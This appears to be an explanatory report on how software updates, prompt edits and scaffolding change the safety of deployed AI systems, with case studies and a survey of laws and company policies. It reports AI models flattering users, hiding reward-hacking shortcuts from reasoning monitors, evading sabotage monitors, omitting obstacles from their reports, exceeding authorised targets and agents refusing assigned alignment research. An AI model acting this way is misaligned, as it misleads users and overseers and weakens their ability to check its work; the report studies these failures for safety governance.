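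The largest experiment on scaffolding and safety, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), found small effects on average. It ran six models on four tests, covering social bias, truthfulness, flattery and unnecessary refusals. Each model answered the questions directly and through three kinds of scaffolding, producing 60,112 scored answers. In one kind, the model alternates between reasoning and acting, and in another, several agents work together. These two kinds each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for treating results as equivalent.

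The third kind splits a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines the answers. It lowered the score by 7.3 points, or about one additional bad answer in every 14. This was partly because most of the copies received their part of a multiple-choice question without the choices, and models score differently on open questions. In a separate comparison, changing the format alone moved scores by roughly 5 to 20 points. Part of the drop may therefore reflect how Gringras measured safety rather than how safely the models would behave in use.

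Averages also hid large differences between models. On the flattery test, the third kind of scaffolding lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, which average to an improvement of one point. Gringras therefore recommends testing each model in each configuration. The study covered fairly mild problems. Opus 4.6 also helped build the software that tested it, but the main finding held without that model's results.

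A study summarised in *AI Safety at the Frontier* found that organisations of AI agents did better on business goals but worse on ethics than single agents running the same model. Only a different underlying model improved the ethics much.

Scaffolding can change while the system is running. *Deviant Machines* (2026) recounts an Anthropic stress test in which several Claude agents shared a notebook. One agent declined to invent new ways of making models misaligned, and later agents with access to the notebook declined too. The performance figures looked normal, and the staff took three days to notice. This was a single episode, and the later agents might have declined anyway. If the notebook was the cause, the agents' behaviour changed without anyone editing the model or its instructions, and a procedure that starts with a change request would have missed it.

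## Updates that altered deployed AI systems

A company that updates a product often changes several things together, whereas laboratory researchers can change one thing about a model and measure the effect. The company may learn of a side effect only from its customers or the police. Waymo, OpenAI and xAI have all had to correct updates to deployed systems. Google has described a similar accident in a training run that never reached a product.

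### Waymo's cars and the stopped school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has put out its stop arm, and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped for such buses but drove on while the signals were still showing. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States.

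Waymo's software already had features that keep a car from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including buses, when the release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users are about to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking it, and moved the car past the bus to clear the way. According to Waymo, this happened only from the August release onwards, so the update introduced the failure.

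As with the bigger pump on the storage tank, an engineer had to trace the effect of the change on a function that nobody meant to alter. A test of the new predictions alone might show an improvement, and the older feature would pass a test with the old predictions. The fault shows up only if someone tests the older feature with the new predictions, with a car waiting at a stopped bus. Waymo did not say in the filing which tests the August release had passed.

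| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo issues the release |
| Mid-September | Most of the fleet has it |
| 22 September | First known failure, found by monitoring cars on the road |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides on an urgent correction |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the correction in stages |
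| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo submits the filing |

Waymo released the software gradually in August and September, but the first failure it knows of came after the software had reached most of the fleet. A gradual release exposes a fault early only if the first cars to receive the software encounter the dangerous situation often enough, and a car may drive for a long time without encountering a stopped school bus.

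The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of no collisions and 12 citations for this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November. Because Waymo owns the cars, it could update them without waiting for customers to bring them in. Every car had the correction more than three weeks before the filing.

Waymo could in principle have gone back to the software it used before 20 August, in which the fault had not appeared. Instead, it wrote new code, which also made other changes to how the cars behave around school buses. Waymo did not explain this choice in the filing. The August release may well have made the cars safer in other ways, and going back would have undone those improvements. But 56 days passed between the first known failure and the last installation of the new code.

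### Did the correction hold?

The first doubts about the correction arose within weeks. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations, and Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's lawyer as saying that five of them came after a reassuring letter from Waymo on 5 November. Some of those five might have involved cars that had not yet received the correction, but that would not explain the three or more incidents that Austin officials reported after 17 November (The Washington Times, 2025).

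NHTSA asked Waymo on 24 November whether it had stopped driving in Austin at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused to suspend its service. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed the correction had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation.

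On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car passed another school bus in Austin, this time for a different reason. The preliminary account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. The car was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent a remote assistance worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past with the bus's stop arms still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

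The November correction was meant to stop the software from prioritising other vehicles' progress over staying stationary for a bus, and it may have done so. But the safety function is to keep the car stationary until the bus withdraws its signals, and on 12 January this depended on a remote worker in another state giving the right answer. In process safety terms, the correction could pass verification while the function failed validation. Revalidation would have had to include the remote worker, just as a test of the Buncefield switch should have included checking the lever's position afterwards.

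More incidents followed on 14 January and, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* (2026), on 25 March. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query into 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the correction was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction.

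The correction clearly did not end the violations, but it is harder to tell whether it reduced them. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the correction was complete. If NHTSA kept collecting reports until it opened the query, its count also covers about nine months of school after the correction. If the correction had no effect and the monthly rate stayed constant, about 82% of the incidents would have come after it. If the share was only just over half, the monthly rate fell by about three-quarters. The total number of incidents would help to settle this, but it is hidden in the public filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

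Waymo says it has received no citation involving a school bus since March, as St-Pierre (2026) also reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. That is encouraging, though a car can pass a bus without being cited. The query is not a finding that the correction failed.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

An OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic, meaning excessively agreeable. It flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI gives its account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

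OpenAI combined several improvements into one model, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. It had developed them separately, and each looked beneficial by itself. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

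A made-up example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. The model learns to prefer whichever has the higher weighted average:

| Weight on users' ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.66 |

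If two teams each propose a change that adds 20% to the weight of users' ratings, each can show that frank answers still score higher than flattering ones under its own change. But flattering answers score higher when both changes are in place, and testing each change alone cannot reveal this.

OpenAI's automated tests of the combined model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not specifically report sycophancy.

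The company had to decide whether a few subjective impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good scores. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's A/B test was weak evidence because it measured users' approval, which had also helped to shape the model. A model that has learned to please people will tend to do well on such a test, even if it pleases them in ways that are bad for them. The expert testers used a different kind of evidence, so their doubts deserved more weight than their number suggests.

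OpenAI also had a written requirement that its pre-release tests did not cover. Its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it had an entire section on the subject. None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. A reviewer who looked for a test of each requirement in the Model Spec would have found the gap.

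### Going back to the old model

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It monitored early use and feedback, which by Sunday had made clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version first and paying users later, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

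OpenAI's correction was much faster than Waymo's, mainly because OpenAI had a working earlier version and decided to return to it. The rollback still took a day, because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. The edit to the system prompt served as a stopgap, but it was also another change to the product, made in a hurry. Experiments on shutdown instructions have shown that a sentence or two can greatly change a model's behaviour, so a company that plans to use such a stopgap should ideally test it in advance.

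A rollback also does not undo the consequences of earlier answers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. If the model encouraged someone to make an impulsive decision on Saturday, restoring the old version on Monday came too late to prevent it.

OpenAI changed its launch process afterwards. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is indirect or qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be small. It concluded that there was no such thing as a "small" launch, and promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their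 known limitations.

That conclusion would be hard to apply literally, since a company that put every edit through the full process would release very little. The commitment to block a launch on qualitative evidence is more useful because it addresses what went wrong in April, when testers had doubts but no figures to support them. Someone still has to decide how much doubt is enough to block a launch, usually when the model looks promising and a release date is set.

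### Grok's instructions, May and July 2025

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. Its behaviour there changed sharply twice in 2025, although xAI had not given it a new model.

On 14 May Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts on unrelated subjects. xAI said the next day that somebody had made an unauthorised edit to the bot's system prompt, telling it to give a particular response on a political topic. The person had got around the company's existing review process for such edits. xAI announced that it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, prevent employees from editing them without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

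Late on 7 July, xAI updated software that prepares material for its Grok bot, and the update reactivated a set of disused instructions. These included reflecting the tone of the post Grok was answering and not being afraid to offend people who were politically correct. Some of the posts it answered were extremist, and Grok produced antisemitic replies and praised Hitler before xAI intervened the next day. In its apology on 12 July, xAI said the update had been active for 16 hours and was independent of the underlying language model. The company removed the old code, restructured the system and promised to publish the new prompt.

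The controls announced in May were sensible for an employee who edits the prompt without permission, but less suited to an authorised code update that changes the prompt as a side effect. A reviewer could find nothing wrong with the code, and the published prompt could stay the same, because neither necessarily shows the complete text that reaches the model. Comparing that text before and after the update should have revealed the extra instructions. The comparison takes little effort and does not require predicting the model's behaviour.

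Retesting the underlying model would have found nothing, because the model had not changed. xAI's later *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports results for the web version and the version that businesses connect to their own software, neither of which is the reply bot on X, where both failures occurred. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes filters on user input and a fixed opening to the system prompt that reminds the model of the company's safety policy. Like an instruction to allow shutdown, that opening text is part of a safety function.

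xAI ran all the tests in the Grok 4 Fast document on what it calls a "near-final" version. The difference from the released model may have been trivial. But a test of a near-final version covers the released one only if somebody has shown that the remaining changes don't matter, and small additions to training can matter a lot.

### When training hides the warning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies use monitoring software to check that reasoning for problems. If a model writes that it cannot solve a programming task and will fake the result, the monitor can flag the answer. Google's experience shows that an update can make this monitoring less effective even when nobody changes the monitor.

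A model can score well without doing the task, for example by writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google penalised such shortcuts in one training run, and that the penalty accidentally reached the model's written reasoning too. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. The run was small and not part of any production model, so there was nothing to recall or roll back. Google analysed it afterwards to estimate how training affects a model's reasoning.

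During the run, features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's answers, even though terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Someone monitoring only those terms would have thought the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, the figures for every 100 shortcuts at the start would be:

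| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

A monitor that caught every mention would have found 89% of the shortcuts at the start and 64% at the end, and the number of shortcuts it missed would have quadrupled.

A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer writing about it, and the training rewards both equally. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning made the model mention shortcuts less, though it comes from one small run and one comparison.

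The written reasoning had become misleading, like the readings from the displaced level sensors at Taum Sauk. Engineers can check a level sensor with a tape measure, but to check a reasoning monitor they need another way to find shortcuts, such as examining the answers themselves. Otherwise, they cannot tell whether a model has stopped cheating or has only stopped mentioning it. Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and gave this run as an example of why.

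This warning can become unreliable for reasons other than training. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what it writes in its reasoning better than any other current model. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the test that measures this ability did not exist yet. A company may therefore need to revise its confidence in a monitor even if the model has not changed since release.

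### GPT-6.2 Astra and the missing obstacles

OpenAI's releases in autumn 2026 show how an update can improve one aspect of safety while making another worse. In September it released GPT-6 Astra. One new test measured whether a model given a very hard or impossible task goes beyond the target it is authorised to work on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its products, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

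That is a large improvement on one measure, but *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on LessWrong, notes that the new model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's and that the model could evade internal monitors in tests of sabotage. This combination is uncomfortable after Google's training run. OpenAI was also cautious about the good results. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it amended the card to explain that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

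GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, it more often failed to mention what had blocked its work, such as a missing file.

A single score could easily hide this. Suppose a company averages ten safety tests, each scored out of 100. Eight stay at 95, the test of workplace conduct rises from 80 to 95, and the test of reporting obstacles falls from 90 to 80. The average rises from 93 to 93.5, so the update looks slightly safer. A separate minimum for each test would catch the decline. Similarly, American nuclear plants may not use less frequent demands to offset a less reliable trip.

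The decline matters more than its weight in an average, because people rely on an agent's reports to discover its other failures. If an agent cannot find last month's inspection records and leaves this out of its summary, the user may assume the inspection was done. A user who knows the records are missing can look for them. Improvements in the agent's other behavior do not help a user who has received the misleading summary.

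OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions. This was quicker than retraining the model, but the correction is in Codex's scaffolding. A business that runs GPT-6.2 Astra in its own software does not automatically get the instructions, and a Codex engineer who later shortens them could bring the omissions back.

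## What AI laws and company policies require when a model changes

OpenAI and xAI did not need anyone's permission to release the updates that made GPT-4o flatter its users and Grok praise Hitler, and for the most part they still would not need it today. Newer laws require developers of the most capable models to assess those models and report on the risks, but the developer usually decides whether an update is big enough to trigger these requirements.

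Two hypothetical changes help to compare the rules. Suppose a company develops a leading general-purpose model and sells a recruitment agent built on it. The agent summarises job applications and ranks the candidates, and a manager decides whom to reject. The company first fine-tunes the model on 5,000 examples to write shorter summaries. Some months later, it lets the agent reject the lowest-ranked candidates by email without asking the manager.

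### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes some uses of AI as "high-risk", including recruitment, credit scoring and some kinds of policing. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on data, accuracy and human oversight. Providers of recruitment software do this assessment themselves.

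Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change, made after a system is on the market or in service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose it was assessed for. A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment. If another company makes the modification, that company takes over the provider's duties, much as under the Machinery Regulation.

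The definition covers the whole system, so changes to instructions, tools or permissions can count, as can changes to the weights. The permission to reject candidates would almost certainly count, unless the provider had planned it, because it removes the manager who was supposed to oversee the agent. The fine-tune is harder to classify because the company would have to test the model to find out its effects. Shorter summaries might, for example, leave out the reason for a career break and make the rankings less accurate for some applicants. ABB described the same circularity in shutdown systems.

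Under Article 43(4), a change to a high-risk system that keeps learning after release does not count as substantial if the provider settled it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. This is similar to the FDA's predetermined change control plans, except that the FDA reviews those plans and the recruitment company would assess its own.

None of this applies yet. A package of amendments that came into force on 27 July postponed the high-risk rules, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's note *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the new date for uses such as recruitment is 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, it is 2 August 2028.

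Most systems already on the market by then will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. According to agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *Digital Omnibus AI Act delay explained*, Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the combination of this provision and the delay "a loophole". The combination gives providers a reason to leave an old system alone, or to redesign it in steps too small to count as significant. Owners of shutdown systems older than IEC 61511 have a similar incentive.

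### How much training makes a new provider

Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Providers must document their models, and providers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm.

A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model becomes a provider only if the extra training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The computing power needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the amount of training text. If the original developer used 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), another company would need to use about 5 trillion to reach the threshold. At 1,000 tokens per example, the recruitment fine-tune uses 5 million tokens, a millionth of the threshold.

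A company that modifies a model but does not know and cannot estimate how much compute was used to train the original uses a fixed threshold instead. The law firm Freshfields gives the threshold as a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. Even a company that exceeds the threshold has duties only for its own modification.

This is a reasonable way to decide who should carry a developer's legal duties, since it spares thousands of small firms, but it would be almost useless for deciding whether a model needs re-testing. Ye and colleagues changed models' behaviour with about 150 questions and answers, and editing a model's instructions or tools requires no training.

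The threshold does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), another law firm's summary, explains that all later training by that developer is part of the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model. The developer of a model with systemic risk must keep assessing it throughout that life cycle. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes the Commission's wording on this requirement.

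### When a model report goes out of date

Developers can show that they meet their duties on systemic risk by following a voluntary code of practice. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires developers who follow it to give the EU's AI Office a report on each model that justifies accepting the model's risks. They must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. This might be further training or new tools that make the model more capable, a serious incident, or a change in how people use the model or connect it to other software.

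If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. Of the AI rules, this is the closest to OSHA's, which also requires review before a change.

For its most capable models, a developer also updates the report at least every six months. METR lists three exceptions in its template:

- The model's capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave) and affordances (such as its tools) have not changed since the last report.
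- The developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

The third exception lets a developer rely on the predecessor's assessment for a derived model under three conditions. The developer must be unable to foresee any materially different way for the derived model to cause large-scale harm. The derived model must score no higher than its predecessor on short, relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The developer must also know of no difference in design, behaviour, tools or safeguards that is likely to increase the risk.

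The developer of a model that qualifies needs much less evidence. It does not need an independent outside evaluation, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It also does not have to publish a summary of the report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The fine-tune for shorter summaries would probably qualify. The last condition is weak because it covers only differences the developer knows about. Models trained on insecure code went on to give malicious advice. Tests of ability would not have revealed this, so a developer who ran only those tests could honestly report no known difference.

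OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets the code, widens one exception. OpenAI will decide every six months whether to update a report, and will consider an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. This condition leaves out changes in propensities and affordances. Read literally, it means a model could become less honest or gain new tools without needing a new report. OpenAI separately promises an update if the model's use or its integration into OpenAI's systems materially increases risk, which should cover the more dangerous tools. OpenAI makes no equivalent promise for a decline in honesty, unless the decline undermines the case for accepting the model's systemic risks.

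### California, New York and the White House

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, but it does not need the state's approval. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise in the report their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

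SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require a report. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* for this purpose as well as for the EU's rules. The framework lists grounds for updating a report under the EU's rules and mentions lighter evaluations that may follow the release of an updated model, but it contains no test for a substantial modification under California law. Nobody would expect a new report for a change that shortens summaries, but an outsider could not tell from the framework whether something like the GPT-4o update would require one.

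New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments agreed with the governor, it closely follows California's law, so it raises the same uncertainty. But it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary national accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set January dates for board reviews and minimum standards for internal controls. The standards are due by 31 January 2027, and what the accord means for model updates will depend largely on them.

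In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter requirements. Still, even a good auditor can do little about untested updates if the standards do not require companies to test them.

### Three company frameworks

The leading developers also have their own policies on severe or catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. The comparison below covers Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

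| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Model is significantly more capable than all those already analysed | Update could plausibly reach a danger threshold that existing safeguards do not address | Material gain that could undermine the case for accepting the risk |
| Compute | No trigger | No trigger | No trigger |
| Elapsed time | Risk report every 3–6 months | None here; six-monthly check under its EU policy | No fixed interval |
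| New deployment conditions | Next risk report covers noteworthy changes to safeguards | Significant changes, such as a major new feature or releasing the weights | Approval for high-risk internal uses once a model reaches a danger threshold |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal advisory group on coverage, leadership on release | Internal "governance function" |

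Google has the clearest procedure for updates. After further training, it typically checks whether the model has become materially more capable, using general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size and origin. It does a full assessment only if it finds a material gain and believes the gain could undermine the reasons for accepting the model's risks. Google compares the new version with the last one that had a full assessment, so it counts a series of small gains together, a protection that the radiation limits at American nuclear plants lack.

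OpenAI's policy covers incremental updates "with unexpectedly significant increases in capability". OpenAI can identify these updates only if it also tests the ones it expects to be minor. According to a footnote, models fine-tuned from a model below the "High" danger threshold ordinarily need no further safety measures unless there is reason to believe their capability has increased significantly.

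Anthropic does not publish a risk report with every release. Each report covers the models in public use on a cutoff date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later. An update released just after the cutoff might therefore not appear in a report for about seven months, unless it was significantly more capable than earlier models. Anthropic may analyse it sooner in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. The company handles its legal obligations in separate policies.

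None of the three frameworks requires a new assessment when a model's behaviour changes without a gain in ability. Google does periodically assess models that are good enough at evading oversight, and Anthropic's risk reports include tests of how models behave. OpenAI published its framework on 15 April 2025, nine days before it began releasing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, but flattery has no obvious bearing on the framework's biological, cyber and self-improvement thresholds. OpenAI later promised, separately from the framework, to block launches over problems such as deception.

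Edits to instructions mostly fall outside the frameworks too. An update like xAI's in July 2025, which left the model unchanged, would probably not have led to re-testing under any of them. OpenAI's framework comes closest to covering tools and permissions, because a significant new feature counts if it makes an earlier report "no longer reasonably applicable".

Google and OpenAI try to allow for later scaffolding by testing models with good tools and settings from the start. The results can still go out of date, because a better setup can raise a model's score, as it did for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI therefore treats each result as a lower bound on what a model can do and promises to reassess its evaluations as needed when techniques improve.

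### The recruitment agent under each regime

The table shows how these rules would apply to the recruitment company's two changes if the high-risk rules were already in force. This assumes that the fine-tune does not make the model more capable.

| Rules | Fine-tune for shorter summaries | Permission to reject candidates |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | New assessment if unplanned and compliance is affected | New assessment, unless planned |
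| AI Act, fine-tuning by another company | No provider duties: far below the threshold | No provider duties: no training |
| EU code of practice | Probably no new report | Probably no new report |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Probably no new report | Probably no new report |
| White House accord | Depends on the January standards | Depends on the January standards |
| Anthropic | No separate analysis | No separate analysis |
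| OpenAI | No full review | No full review |
| Google | Quick capability check | No check |

Only the high-risk rules clearly require a review of the new permission, and they don't apply for another year. The difference makes sense because the code, the state laws and the company frameworks are about catastrophes. Unfair rejections can seriously harm applicants, but they are not that kind of harm.

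The requirements might differ for a more dangerous permission, such as letting the company's internal coding agent edit the software that monitors other agents. The recruitment rules would not apply. Google would require approval if the agent's model had reached one of its danger thresholds and the work counted as a high-risk internal use. OpenAI's advisory group would have to judge whether the existing reports still applied. Anthropic would have to report any noteworthy change to the safeguards it had described, but generally in its next risk report, after the agent had started work.

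### Broad discretion or defined triggers

All three companies once had numerical triggers based on "effective compute", which counts both extra computing power and more efficient use of it. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google's May 2024 framework set a goal of new evaluations at every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic used a fourfold increase or three months of improvements from further training, and extended the three months to six in October 2024. The frameworks compared above do not include these triggers.

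A compute trigger is reached sooner when progress is faster. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it quadruples about every seven months; if it grows a hundredfold, it quadruples about every three and a half. But small fine-tunes never reach such a trigger, and compute has become a less reliable guide to capability. OpenAI pointed out in its 2025 framework that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before.

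Anthropic's main reason for the longer interval was that testing every three months had led its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough ones and better methods. The company also argued that tests fixed in advance may miss new risks or be too cautious. When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, it added that detailed lists of future safeguards had proved too rigid.

Discretion can also lead a company to be careful. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model, and announced this in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) without waiting for proof that Astra had crossed the threshold. However, Astra was a large advance that its developers were already watching closely, so this case is weak evidence of how they treat minor updates.

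Critics doubt that policies this flexible bind anyone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that the rewrite broke promises people had relied on for important decisions, and describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged OpenAI's 2025 version better than its predecessor but underspecified. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes several of Google's changes but objects that the company still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

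Anthropic's experience is a good argument against running a full assessment every three months, but not against running a short check at fixed points. In METR's template, the developer runs light, possibly automated tests at each doubling of effective compute, after each phase of further training, and before giving a model new tools or giving new teams access to it. If the model's capabilities, propensities, configuration or affordances have changed materially, the developer then runs a full assessment. METR offers this as an example for developers to adapt and does not endorse it as sufficient.

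Defined triggers are also much easier for an outsider to verify. An auditor with access to the records can check whether a company tested a model before giving it a new tool. The auditor would have to repeat much of the company's analysis to find out whether it was right to call an update immaterial.

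## Process-safety change control applied to an AI agent

A developer that runs new tests at every defined trigger still has to decide which old results it can keep. Several groups have published proposals for this, which differ mainly in what makes old evidence expire.

### When old evidence expires

Some of the proposals rely on safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Cârlan and colleagues suggested "dynamic" safety cases for AI, in which the developer links claims to measurements it keeps collecting, so that a bad measurement casts doubt on the linked claim.

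*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea with a template for updates. The template's main claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe" after a given update. To support the claim, the developer needs a formal change procedure with a way to roll back, a comparison with the previous version, ongoing measurements that stay within preset limits, and a record of the approval. Every update therefore puts the old evidence in doubt until the developer has compared the new version with the previous one.

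The comparison is the weak part because the template requires only that safety benchmarks show no statistically significant decline. Suppose the old version fails one test in 100 and the new version fails five. The difference is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.2), so the update passes even though it may fail five times as often. Lee and colleagues use a better rule for another kind of safety case, in which the developer must show that any decline is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. Under that rule, running fewer tests makes an update less likely to pass, rather than more likely.

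A safety case can also have an expiry date. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes an example for a fictional company, RobotCorp, in which the main claim covers the system and its updates for three months. An expiry date helps catch changes that nobody noticed, but by itself it would not address a bad update on the second day. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), on automated vehicles, has a stricter standard. It requires the safety argument to remain valid at all times after deployment, and relies heavily on data from the road to keep it up to date.

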